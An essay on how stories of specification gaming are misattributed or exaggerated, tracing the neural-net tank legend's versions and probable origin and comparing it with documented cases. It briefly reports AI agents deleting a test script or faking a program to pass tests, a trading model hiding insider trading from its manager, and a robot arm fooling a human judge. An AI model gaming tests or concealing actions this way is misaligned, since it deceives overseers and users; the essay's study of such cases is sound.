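# Apocryphal, misattributed and exaggerated stories of specification gaming

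## What these stories are and how their sources can be graded

Teachers of artificial intelligence often tell a story in which the US Army trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network got every picture right, including ones it had not seen before, but did no better than chance on a new batch. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the pictures of empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Nobody has found a record of this event. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story from the early 1990s onward, describes more than five years of searching by several people, who found only later writers citing one another.

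The tank story is one of many in which a machine does what its designers asked for rather than what they wanted. Researchers repeat these stories in lectures, at conferences and in blog posts, usually as warnings. Many describe real events documented in papers. Others began with a real event but changed as people retold them, and a few, probably including the tank story, are not based on any real event.

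These stories change easily because hardly anybody writes them down at the time. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe this problem in their own field, where programs breed candidate solutions and keep the best. When a run produces something absurd, they explain, the researcher normally fixes the bug and carries on, and the result never reaches a paper. It survives by word of mouth, which they call "prone to error and outright loss". They asked colleagues for first-hand accounts and published 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, did the same for machine learning in general, publishing 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new, with a source for each. In their call for contributions, they explained that with stories passed on by word of mouth, "we do not know to what extent they are true".

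### Wrong goals and bad data

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective while defeating the purpose behind it. Researchers also call it reward hacking when the objective is a numerical reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot could earn the reward by cleaning, or by switching off its camera so that it finds no messes. The closest human equivalent is a perverse incentive, a reward that leads people to worsen the problem it targets, as when a bounty on a pest tempts someone to breed it.

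In specification gaming, the learning method works properly. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place the fault in how people specified the task, and add that a strong learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that the developers or users did not intend. Researchers can use a definition like this to count cases. In one of the paper's tests, a language model plays a customer-service agent with instructions to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measure how much more often it leaves the link out for an angry customer than for a contented one.

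Shortcut learning is a different fault, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in its data but that its designers did not want it to use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a very small example. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned only where the shapes were. The position of the shapes, like the weather in the tank story, is an example of dataset bias, a difference between classes that comes from how people collected the data and not from the thing the model should recognise.

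The usual safeguard, a held-out test, does not catch dataset bias when the held-out examples share it. Researchers split their examples at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. This is good at exposing overfitting, which happens when a model fits the training examples so closely (by memorising them, for instance) that it fails on others of the same sort. But at least three rules would pass the held-out test for stars and moons: going by shape, going by position, or counting the white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training set can separate these rules. Varying the size of the shapes at random, for example, would defeat the pixel-counting rule. Tellers of the tank story often confuse overfitting with dataset bias. In some versions the network fails on the Army's own held-out photographs, which would be overfitting,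 and in others it fails on photographs from a new source, which would be dataset bias.

People tell stories of all these kinds as if they made the same point, with some justification. Geirhos and colleagues treat reward hacking as a kind of shortcut, and group a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing with an image classifier that recognised cows by the grass around them. In both cases, the machine found a different solution from the one its designers had in mind. The border between these kinds is also not perfectly sharp, since Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification.

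Still, dataset bias and a wrong objective need different repairs. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the process went wrong, and write that a wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A correct objective can also end badly if the training data are too few or poorly chosen. For example, their robot might learn mopping habits in an office that would be dangerous on a factory floor. More photographs in more kinds of weather would have fixed the Army's network, but no number of photographs would fix the robot that turns off its camera, and a more capable robot would only find that solution sooner. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* goes further and calls dataset bias largely self-limiting, because a system's mistakes in use supply new examples to correct it. That seems too hopeful where nobody notices the mistakes. But even if the tank story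 were true, it would be evidence of careless data collection and very little evidence about machines that pursue the wrong goal.

### How a story parts from its record

A primary source is a record made by someone who ran or witnessed the event, such as a paper, log, transcript or signed account. A story's provenance is the chain of sources linking its current version to its earliest record. Four terms describe what can go wrong along that chain.

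An apocryphal story is one that people tell as fact although nobody has found a primary source for it, like the tank story. The label is provisional, because someone could still find a source.

A misattributed story credits the wrong person, system, method or cause. Researchers once deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by looking for snow, to see whether people could spot the flaw. In the popular version, the network learned to do this by accident.

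An exaggerated story describes a real event with more drama, autonomy or generality than the record supports. Many people have heard that OpenAI's model GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Conflation merges separate events into one. One simulated robot arm flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it, and another hovered between the camera and an object so that the human judge thought it was grasping the object. A lecturer who remembered one arm doing both would be conflating them. A story can have more than one of these faults.

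### Six kinds of origin

Many people repeating a story adds no evidence if they all got it from one another. The strength of the evidence depends on the original source, which in this field is usually one of six kinds.

A story's origin may be only a question or a hypothetical. The cleaning robot is a hypothetical, and the people who came up with it call it fictional. Such an origin shows that someone saw how a failure could happen, and anyone can check the reasoning, but it is not evidence that any machine behaved that way. The tank story probably began like this, with a remark from the audience at a talk in the 1960s.

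A joke or rumour describes an event but has no witness. Alex Irpan, who works on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), has passed on a friend's story of a simulated arm that had to reach a point above a table. The arm slammed the table until the table fell over and the target landed beside the arm. Irpan said that he had heard this second hand and had seen no video, though he found it plausible. It is plausible, but people also repeat invented stories because they are plausible. An investigator can learn from a rumour what practitioners are ready to believe and perhaps whom to ask next. Jokes belong in the same class once somebody repeats them as true.

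One person's uncorroborated account is better evidence. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, although rats see colour poorly, and that were in fact smelling the paint. A footnote gives the source as Nicholas Rawlins, who told one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in November 2019. A named person who can be reached can give the place and date, and has a reputation to lose. But nobody can use a memory some 25 years old to check how many rats ran the maze or how large the effect was. Such testimony is more credible when the speaker was there and the story embarrasses them. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, wrote "I was so embarrassed" about an insect classifier from his own project that relied on the bubbles in the specimens' alcohol and ignored the insects.

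A controlled demonstration is a failure that researchers set up on purpose, to study it or to test a tool. Examples include the wolf-and-dog classifier and many safety tests in which a language model plays an assistant at a fictional company. These demonstrations show that the behaviour is possible under the stated conditions, and often whether a given tool detects it, but not that it arises on its own. Summerfield and colleagues object that some of the scenarios close off every acceptable route to the model's goal, so the results reveal little about what the model would do in a less contrived setting. Dharna and colleagues left most staged tests out of their collection because they wanted behaviour that surprised people working on something else.

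A published experiment lets outsiders see what the system was, what its objective was and what it did, and try to repeat the work. Popov and colleagues reported the Lego case in a 2017 robotics paper. Their simulated arm earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, and turning the block over raised that face without any stacking. Such a paper doesn't show that other robots would do the same, and one striking episode doesn't show how common the behaviour is. Summerfield and colleagues draw this lesson from the apes that researchers taught to sign in the 1960s and 1970s. Observers made much of a chimpanzee called Washoe, who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, analysed the signs statistically, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing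 it.

A full transcript or log is the best source for the order of events. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of AI agents at work on server and programming tasks, includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 spent fifteen turns failing to configure a server and then deleted the test script. The smaller GPT-5 Mini could not build a piece of database software, so it read the test file and made a fake program that produced the expected output. *SysAdmin* quotes the model's written reasoning and interprets it as deliberate deception. The log proves that the model made the fake program, but the deception is an interpretation, and researchers disagree about how faithfully such written reasoning reflects the process that produced the action. The transcript also needs to be complete. In the TaskRabbit case, the prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what hints the researcher gave.

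No single ranking of these origins suits every purpose. A log is enough to establish what happened in one run, but an experiment with many runs is a better guide to how often it happens. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Position* about research on human-like failings in AI, such as deception. They argue that a record of behaviour can be enough to justify monitoring a model or investigating further, but that a claim about why the model behaved that way needs experiments that alter the suspected cause and test the alternatives.

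### What the teller needs the story for

How much a story's origin matters depends on how the story is used. An invented case can illustrate an idea as well as a real one. The cleaning robot, for example, never existed, but it explains reward hacking well. Neil Fraser, who put the tank story on the web in 1998, added that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", and he had a point as far as explanation goes. Whether people should keep telling doubtful stories is a separate dispute.

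Stories have to meet a higher standard when the teller wants the audience to worry, fund research or pass a law. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest the researchers ran to collect such stories, because they thought the field needed "credible, compelling examples" to raise awareness of AI risk. They asked for cases that others could reproduce, gave awards to nine of 295 submissions, and marked in red the phrases in the winning prompts that nudged the model. An openly imaginary scenario can also motivate people through its argument, but a story told as fact moves them because they think it happened, so it has to be true. Decisions about money or law also require some idea of how common the problem is. Summerfield and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers publish a count and a description of the circumstances with every anecdote.

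An existence proof uses one real case to show that something can happen, so it fails completely if the case is not real. Summerfield and colleagues quote a modest example from researchers whose language model, playing a stock trader, acted on an insider tip and hid this from its manager. The researchers wrote that they had a single example, drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was, and would "treat this as an existence proof". The case must also be an instance of what it is meant to show. The wolf-and-dog classifier is real, but it proves only that people can train a network to rely on snow, which is not what people who tell the story want it to prove. A bad example does not make the general claim false. Anyone who needs an existence proof of shortcut learning can use the stars-and-moons example instead of the tank story, and Geirhos and colleagues have published the code for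 it.

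## The tank classifier story and its many versions

The earliest dated telling is from a 1991 television history of computing, *The Machine That Changed the World*. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* places it about 34 minutes into the fourth episode and credits it to Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and long-standing critic of AI. Marvin Minsky, who helped to found AI research at MIT, was also interviewed for the episode and later told his own version. In Britain the series was called *The Dream Machine*, the title used in ACMI's museum catalogue entry for *The Thinking machine*. The exact date is uncertain. The essay gives 8 November, while Plex's listing for *The Machine That Changed the World* gives 7 December. The LEO Computers Society, which preserves the history of an early British computer, puts the series on Sunday evenings, which fits neither date.

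People had probably been telling the story aloud for years by then. Chris Brew recalled in 2017 that he heard it in 1984, with pigeons in place of the neural network. Another person remembered a lecturer telling it on a master's course in 1990. Those memories are too old to date the story reliably, but it was already complete when it reached print, so it had presumably been developing for some time.

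### The printed versions

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, called the tank story "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". Connectionism is the attempt to produce intelligence with neural networks, and the brothers set the story in the early days of the perceptron, a simple network from the late 1950s. In their version, an army photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The network sorted the pictures correctly, including some it had not trained on, but failed on further pictures of the same wood. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows instead of tanks. The brothers thought that a network that groups things strangely may have its own idea of what counts as the same type,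 and that it would need something like a human brain and upbringing to share ours.

Hubert Dreyfus told the story again that year in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a revision of a 1972 book that did not include it. The wording is nearly identical, but Dreyfus (1992) leaves out "the legend of" and so presents the story as fact. He also adds that the army took the tank pictures "on a later day". In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the programmer Jeff Kaufman compared the two passages and pointed out that neither cites a source. Both came out in the same year, so the dates do not show which version Dreyfus wrote first.

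In April 1994 Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell used the story in a review of neural networks for chemical analysis and named the BBC programme *Horizon* as their source. It seems likely that they were thinking of *The Dream Machine*, a different series, because their version has the same weather as Dreyfus's, with sun for the tanks and cloud for the empty forest. If they remembered correctly, a *Horizon* episode could be older than every other version. Hugh Cartwright's book on data analysis included a near copy of their paragraph in 2000, with the same mention of the television programme.

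In September 1994 Fernando Pereira, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told the tank story in the RISKS Forum, an online digest about the dangers of computers, during a discussion of whether a bank could hide discrimination inside a neural network. In his version, a US defence contractor trained a network to detect tanks, but it failed on new images from the client because the original pictures with tanks differed in average brightness from those without. Pereira called the story possibly apocryphal and asked whether it had happened or was "urban folklore".

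Fraser (1998) supplied many of the now-familiar details. In his telling, the Pentagon of the 1980s wanted a camera on every tank to warn the crew of threats. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone, and locked half of each in a vault. The network classified the vault photographs correctly, but the Pentagon was suspicious and commissioned another set, on which the network's answers were random. Fraser also put the tanks under cloud, whereas Dreyfus, Goodacre and a 1997 book by Vasant Dhar and Roger Stein had all put them in sunshine. Most later versions that compare tanks with empty scenery agree with Fraser. The swap doesn't affect the moral, so, like a repeated misprint, it helps show who copied whom.

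The clearest case of copying, or at least of a shared source, is Linda Null and Julia Lobur's textbook on computer architecture, first published in 2003. It includes the 200 photographs, the half kept secret, the Pentagon's suspicion and a closing joke about an expensive detector of sunny days. But it omits Fraser's admission that the story might be apocryphal, and presents the project as something the US military really did. The passage remained in the third edition.

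Other versions from that decade changed the setting. A 2002 Rice University lecture presented the story as fact and set it in the 1991 Gulf War, with robot tanks that fired at everything or at nothing. In the version told by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who called it "perhaps apocryphal", the army was sorting real tanks from plywood ones. Gordon Rugg's 2007 statistics textbook called it a probable urban legend, then told it with NATO tanks in Arizona and Warsaw Pact tanks on the steppes. *Neural nets find niche*, a 2008 trade article in Defense One, said that almost everyone in the field had heard the story and that it might be apocryphal.

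Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, retold the story in 2008 with Fraser's numbers. He warned more frankly that he had seen it in several places, sometimes as fact, and had never found an original source. He also used it to argue that training an advanced AI's goals from examples could go badly wrong, which brought the story into the debate about catastrophic risk. People who repeated his version did not always include his warnings. In the forum post *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a reader quoted his version but could no longer find where it came from, and asked for real cases that had done serious damage.

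Minsky told two stories in a video from 2011. In one, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner of the page differed between the two sets. The friend checked and agreed that the machine had used this clue. In the other, a perceptron seemed to find camouflaged tanks in a forest, but a few hours later its makers discovered that someone had developed the two rolls of film differently. Minsky was involved in the Bach story himself, but for the tanks he named no person, place or year beyond "one of our research institutions" in the United States, so his authority adds little to the tank story's credibility.

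In October 2017 the *New York Times* printed a version from Tomaso Poggio of MIT in an article about a program said to infer sexual orientation from faces. In his version, the Army wanted to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The article called the story a "classic parable" but did not question whether it happened. James Bridle's book *New Dark Age* (2018) gave the Fraser version, with the tanks in sunshine again, and called it "probably apocryphal".

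Dated tellings from 2024 to 2026 are hard to find. SANN's *Tanks A Lot!*, an undated documentation page for a neural network library, sets the story in the Reagan years and calls it an urban myth. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 29*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI harms, describes the story as "potentially apocryphal" but lists the United States Government as both the alleged developer of the system and the party it harmed. The editors documented the incident with the database's *Report 422*, which is a copy of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

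### What varies

| Telling | Who and when | Photographs | Telltale feature | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | An army, early days of the perceptron | A wood with and without tanks | Shadows | New pictures of the same wood |
| Pereira, 1994 | US defence contractor, no date | Scenes with and without tanks | Average brightness | New images from the client |
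| Fraser, 1998 | Pentagon, 1980s | 200, half with tanks behind trees | Colour of the sky | New set for the Pentagon |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | US military, Gulf War | Friendly and enemy tanks | Picture quality and weather | Robot tanks misfired in tests |
| Hayles, 2006 | An army, no date | Real and plywood tanks | Clouds | A third set of pictures |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO researchers, no date | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Gloomy weather | Live demonstration to the military |
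| Yudkowsky, 2008 | US Army, no date | 200, half with camouflaged tanks | Clouds | The Pentagon's own tests |
| Minsky, 2011 | US research institution, no date | A forest with and without tanks | Film development | Makers noticed within hours |
| Blay Whitby, 2012 | Unnamed team, no date | A firing range with and without tanks | Time of day, from shadow angles | Network "saw" a fully hidden tank |
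| Reddit user, 2015 | US Army, 1980s | NATO tanks in northern Germany | Trees | Tests in other places, including desert |
| *New York Times*, 2017 | US Army, no date | American and Russian tanks | Brightness | Analysts noticed later |

These versions do not all describe the same technical fault. In the tellings by Dreyfus, Pereira, Fraser and Yudkowsky, the network succeeds on photographs set aside from the original batch and fails only on newly taken ones, as expected from dataset bias. In Andrew Ilachinski's book on cellular automata (2001), and in a 2012 book by Dennis Polis about God and the mind, the network learns its training pictures but fails when tested on others. This sounds like overfitting, yet both writers blame the light or the weather. Their explanation fits only if the test pictures were taken on other days, which neither writer mentions, because a rule based on light or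 weather should also have worked on other pictures from the original batch.

In their version of the story, Null and Lobur describe a network with one output for each pixel, which marks the pixels that belong to a tank, and then report that the military built exactly this. But a network that has to show where the tank is cannot succeed just by detecting the colour of the sky.

In Whitby's version, which he introduced as a famous urban myth, the network correctly answers "tank" for a picture in which a sand dune completely hides the tank, and the older researchers become suspicious because the answer is right. In the blogger Alexander Harrowell's 2017 version, a network looks for Soviet tanks in satellite pictures. Harrowell explained that the Red Army usually trained in good weather. If so, sunshine would have been a real clue to where the tanks were, though not in a war fought in the rain.

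The versions also call for different fixes. Adjusting every picture to the same average brightness would correct for the badly developed film in Minsky's version, but not for the angle of the shadows. For that, the Army would need photographs taken at all hours of the day. A network that had learned to recognise German trees would need pictures from other landscapes.

A documented military case resembles the Dreyfus version. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews work on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that two US defence research agencies released in the late 1990s. Its training and test images share the same background clutter, and accuracy on the standard test has been near 99% for several years. When Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Zhou and colleagues trained a network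 on the clutter alone, and it still got over 40% right, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten vehicle types. MSTAR came too late to be the source of the tank story, but it shows that a classifier can score almost perfectly on military vehicles while relying heavily on the background.

### Signs of an urban legend

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares the story with the usual features of urban legends and finds that it has nearly all of them. Tellers attribute the work to an impressive but vague institution, such as the Army or the Pentagon, and never name a laboratory, project or researcher whom anyone could ask. They heard the story in a class or at a conference. When they cite something in print, the citations usually lead back to Dreyfus, who gives no source.

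Each teller draws a firm moral from the story, but the morals differ. Goodacre and his colleagues wanted chemists to choose their examples carefully, Fraser warned that nobody can analyse a large network, and Polis concluded that training a network is mindless. Some details, such as the vault, the plywood and Arizona, are too exact for a story with no source. Kaufman noticed that the story also appeals to audiences because it lets them feel cleverer than the experts. He took this as a reason for doubt, since experts would be unlikely to make such a mistake.

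Some of Kaufman's other reasons have not held up so well. He argued that many people must have worked on such a project and that none had come forward to set the record straight. But the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had already done so by email in 2013, though he remembered asking a question at a talk in the 1960s, not a failed project. Kaufman also thought it suspicious that the earliest writers called the story a legend only five or ten years after it could have happened. He withdrew this argument in 2017, when a commenter showed him a 1964 paper on tank recognition.

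The contradictions between versions don't prove that nothing happened, because true stories also change as people repeat them. According to one popular tale, the founders of AI claimed in 1956 that a single graduate student could solve computer vision in a summer. They actually wrote in a 1955 proposal, which anyone can read, that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems. Variation mostly shows that people repeated a story without a text in front of them. One version of the tank story could still be right in every detail, or tellers could have merged two real events, one involving film and the other weather.

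The missing record is better evidence against the story. A distorted true story can usually be traced to some obscure document, and several people spent years looking for one here without success. Their failure proves less if a document was lost or kept secret, and the Army did classify the reports of at least one tank-recognition project in the 1960s. The vault, the robot tanks and the failed demonstration appear only in later versions that cite no new source for them, so they are probably inventions, even if the story grew out of a smaller real event. The number of photographs may be an exception. It appears in Fraser's version but not in those of Dreyfus, Goodacre and Pereira, yet the 1964 paper used similar numbers of images.

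## Where the tank story came from and whether it could have happened

In February 2013 Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had founded an imaging company in the early 1960s, emailed Eliezer Yudkowsky that the tank story "comes from me". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces the message. Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had gone to a meeting in Los Angeles where somebody gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect army tanks in a picture. The speaker had two pictures of the same field, one with tanks and one without. At the end of the talk Fredkin remarked that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell "a bright picture and a dim picture" apart.

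Fredkin's account describes a question and leaves out most of the legend, including the second batch of photographs, the disappointed Pentagon and any finding that he had been right. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that Fredkin would have heard if anyone had proved the point, because the field was small and he knew many people in it. That is reasonable, although a military laboratory could have checked and kept the answer secret.

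Fredkin's email relies on a fifty-year-old memory and does not name the speaker, the institution or the year. Two things count in its favour. His company, Information International, had its offices in Los Angeles and did image work, much of it for military customers, so he had a reason to attend such a talk. He also put the tanks in sunshine, as Dreyfus and Goodacre did in early printed versions, whereas Yudkowsky, to whom he was writing, put them under cloud. So Fredkin did not get the weather from Yudkowsky, though he might have got it from Dreyfus's book, which had been in print for two decades.

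### The tank project at Philco

The other possible source is a documented project. In 1964 Laveen Kanal and Neil Randall of the electronics company Philco-Ford published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, which is at least early enough to be the source. An earlier suggestion was an Army data collection at Fort Carson in 1993, but *Detecting Tanks* rules that out because Dreyfus had already printed the story in 1992.

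Liu (2024) describes the network in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*. A filter first turned each grey photograph into a 32 by 32 grid of black or white points. These 1,024 points fed 24 units. Each unit added up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and answered yes or no depending on whether the total passed a threshold. A last unit combined the 24 answers into a verdict. The engineers calculated the weights of the 24 units with linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method for finding the weighted sum that best separates two groups of examples. According to Liu, the last unit learned by the perceptron rule, which adjusts the weights after each mistake. But Kanal wrote in a 1991 foreword to a book on neural networks that the team had set the weights at every level by statistical estimation, not by repeated training.

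Kanal also wrote that the method worked well enough that the Army agency behind the project classified the final reports, although the work had been open until then. The funding the team expected then went to a group working on optical filters. Kanal had reason to view his own project favorably, and agencies classify research for reasons other than success. But *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* notes that neither the paper nor the foreword mentions a failure or any later test that could have exposed one.

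A later article by the same team, published in 1968 and reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), shows what such a machine would have had to do. Kanal, Randall and their colleague T. J. Harley wanted to screen reconnaissance photographs, discarding the empty ones so that human interpreters had fewer to study. They assumed that a typical frame covered 1,000 by 1,000 feet and showed detail down to one foot. The machine would have to look for a target at each of a million points, in 60 orientations and for 100 kinds of target, or six billion decisions per frame. To raise only one false alarm in every 100 frames, it would have to make fewer than two such errors per trillion decisions.

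The engineers remarked that many researchers of the time considered 80 or 90 percent accuracy very good. A classifier that raised a false alarm once in a thousand decisions would have produced six million false alarms on a single frame. So a network could sort a few hundred pictures almost perfectly, regardless of the weather in them, and still be useless to the Army. The article also fits the legend badly because the team hoped to detect 95 percent of targets in plain view and warned that camouflage would lower the figure, whereas the network in the story finds tanks hidden behind trees.

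### How a question could have become a legend

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* combines the two leads into one history. Between about 1960 and 1963, Kanal and Randall present early results, and Fredkin asks his question, which nobody in the room can answer. Somebody who likes the criticism repeats it to colleagues, and after a few retellings the suggestion that the network might have learned brightness becomes a claim that it did. The engineers could have corrected the rumour by publishing more results, but the Army has classified them and the team has moved on to other work. Listeners want to know why the pictures differed and how the researchers found out, so tellers supply answers, such as a new set of photographs or badly developed film. Eventually a version reaches Dreyfus, who prints it, and careful writers later use his text to correct other versions.

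Nobody has shown that Fredkin was listening to Kanal or Randall, and several details count against it. Fredkin remembered a "random net", a term that suits early perceptrons, whose wiring was partly random. But Kanal (1993), in *On pattern, categories, and alternate realities*, recalled that he had turned from perceptron training to statistical methods by the time he joined Philco in 1962. His group at his previous employer, General Dynamics, had built a perceptron-type system called the Adaptive Pattern Encoder (APE) in 1961 and 1962, but he did not connect it with tanks. Fredkin may have used "random net" loosely.

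A bigger problem is that the Philco photographs, which were aerial shots, appear to have similar lighting throughout, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. If so, it could not have been obvious to anyone looking at them that some were taken on sunny days and others on cloudy days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also raises the possibility that Fredkin's question may have prompted the team to reduce its images to black and white. But Harley, Kanal and others wrote in a 1962 report that their filter "eliminates absolute brightness scale", so Fredkin would have had to ask his question before then.

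There is a little evidence on the other side. Tom White recalled in 2017 that Minsky used to tell the tank story in classes at MIT in about 1997, apparently adding that the results were classified. That detail matches what happened at Philco, although any story about a military project might include it. The later steps of the reconstruction don't depend on who gave the talk, and they describe a common way for rumours to grow, but there is little direct evidence for them. Nobody has produced a telling from the roughly twenty years between the talk and 1984, when Chris Brew heard the version with pigeons.

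*Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) describes a machine that better fits the phrase "random net". Albert Murray worked at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with the Mark I Perceptron, which took its input from a 20 by 20 grid of light sensors. He trained half of the machine to respond to the outline of a ship, and it then recognised the ship in all 12 test positions on a plain background and in 10 of 12 against clutter. But the sensors registered only black and white, which would have reduced a real photograph to blotches, so Murray traced objects from aerial photographs and filled them in as silhouettes. The only tanks in his experiments were the oil storage tanks of a "tank farm", represented by a regular pattern of dots. Murray also gave his talk in Washington. He planned to add shades of grey next, so somebody may later have shown a similar machine the kind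 of pictures that Fredkin remembered, but that is a guess.

The story may have another source in records that were restricted. For example, the CIA released *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a technical report on experiments with aerial reconnaissance photographs, only in 2005. Terrence Sejnowski wrote in a 2018 book that Takeo Kanade's program for his 1974 doctorate could find a tank in one image but struggled when the position and lighting changed, but Liu found only face recognition in Kanade's dissertation. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues against an unknown project because half a century should have been enough for one to leave spin-offs or declassified reports. Liu also found little research on recognising tanks.

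The story therefore most probably began with Fredkin's question, or one very like it, about someone's early network. Kanal and Randall are the best-documented candidates for the speakers, but the evidence for them is only that the period and subject match, and most of the details in Fredkin's email don't fit them.

### Whether a network could learn the weather

Fredkin's suspicion was technically sound, as a small example shows. In this example, each photograph is a grid of pixels with values from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the classifier uses only the average pixel value. The tank photographs come from a cloudy day and have averages between 70 and 110, while the photographs of empty forest come from a sunny day and have averages between 140 and 180. A rule that labels a photograph "tank" whenever its average is below 125 gets every training photograph right. If the researchers set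 aside 50 photographs of each kind for testing, the rule gets all 100 of those right too, because they come from the same two days.

The researchers then take 50 new photographs with tanks and 50 without, half of each under cloud and half in sunshine. The rule labels all 50 cloudy pictures "tank", correctly for 25 of them, and all 50 sunny pictures "no tank", also correctly for 25. It gets 50 out of 100 right, the same as random guessing would on average.

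The score alone doesn't show the pattern of the network's answers, which would depend on the weather in the new photographs. If they all came from one sunny day, the rule would again get 50 right, but by answering "no tank" every time. If tanks now appeared only in sunshine and empty forest only under cloud, it would get every picture wrong. Fraser wrote that the network's answers on the Pentagon's pictures were completely random, which would require the Pentagon to have photographed both tanks and empty forest in mixed weather. No one who tells the story mentions this. A real investigator who saw the same answer 100 times in a row, or 100 wrong answers, would have found the cause much more easily.

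A perfect score on a small collection of military images is plausible in itself. *A Neural Network Architecture*, a later paper from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reports that a system trained and tested on 40 images of military vehicles recognised tanks, howitzers and armoured personnel carriers without a mistake. The paper describes the result as preliminary because there were so few images.

The filter in the Philco project would have defeated the brightness rule. It was a Laplacian, which replaces each pixel with four times its own value minus the values of the four pixels next to it. If a pixel has the value 120 and its four neighbours are all 100, the filter gives 4 × 120 − 400 = 80. If a brighter day adds 50 to every pixel, the centre becomes 170 and the neighbours 150, and the filter gives 4 × 170 − 600 = 80 again. Any amount added to the whole picture is added four times and subtracted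 four times, so it cancels. In an evenly lit patch of sky the filter gives zero, whether the sky is bright or dull, and only edges and spots remain.

Sunlight doesn't add the same amount everywhere, though. If it multiplies every value by 1.5, the centre becomes 180, the neighbours 150, and the output rises from 80 to 120. The engineers then had to turn the output into black or white. With a cut-off at 100, this pixel would come out differently on the dim day and the bright day, so some information about the light could get through. Sunshine also casts shadows with sharp edges, and the filter keeps edges. A network that received only filtered images could still, in principle, have learned to tell a wood with shadows from one without, which is the fault in Dreyfus's version. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* goes too far if it relies on the filter alone to conclude that the Philco network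 was immune. Similar lighting in all the photographs would be the better protection.

### The insects and the bubbles

Something very close to the tank story did happen in an insect project that embarrassed Thomas Dietterich. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes his account. The aim was to recognise 54 classes of insect from photographs. The specimens were kept in vials, with one class to a box, and the students Dietterich hired photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol around the specimens and differed from day to day, so they could help identify the class. The classifier performed surprisingly well. Then the team made a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influence the classifier's answer, and it highlighted the bubbles.

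The structure is the same as in the legend, with boxes in place of weather, but a diagnostic tool revealed the fault rather than a failed demonstration to a general. Dietterich called it "the oldest mistake in the book", and he made it despite already knowing the tank story.

His advice was to randomise even without knowing what one is controlling for. If the students had drawn vials at random from all the boxes, each day's photographs would have included many kinds of insect, and the bubbles would not have predicted which insect was in the picture. Shuffling the photographs afterwards would not have helped, because each insect's bubbles would have appeared in both the training and held-out halves. The Army in the story could likewise have photographed the wood both with and without tanks on each day, even if it did not suspect that the weather mattered.

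### Would present methods catch it?

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that an image classifier from about 2017 would be much less likely to make the same mistake than one from the 1960s, though some of its reasons are stronger than others.

One is that researchers usually standardise the pixel values before training, which tends to remove differences in brightness, but this depends on how they do it. In the example above, the two groups average about 90 and 160. If the researchers subtract the average of the whole collection, 125, from every picture, the groups end up at −35 and +35 and are just as easy to separate. Both groups average zero only if the researchers subtract each picture's own average. Many standard methods use one fixed set of numbers for every picture, so they would leave the difference in brightness in place.

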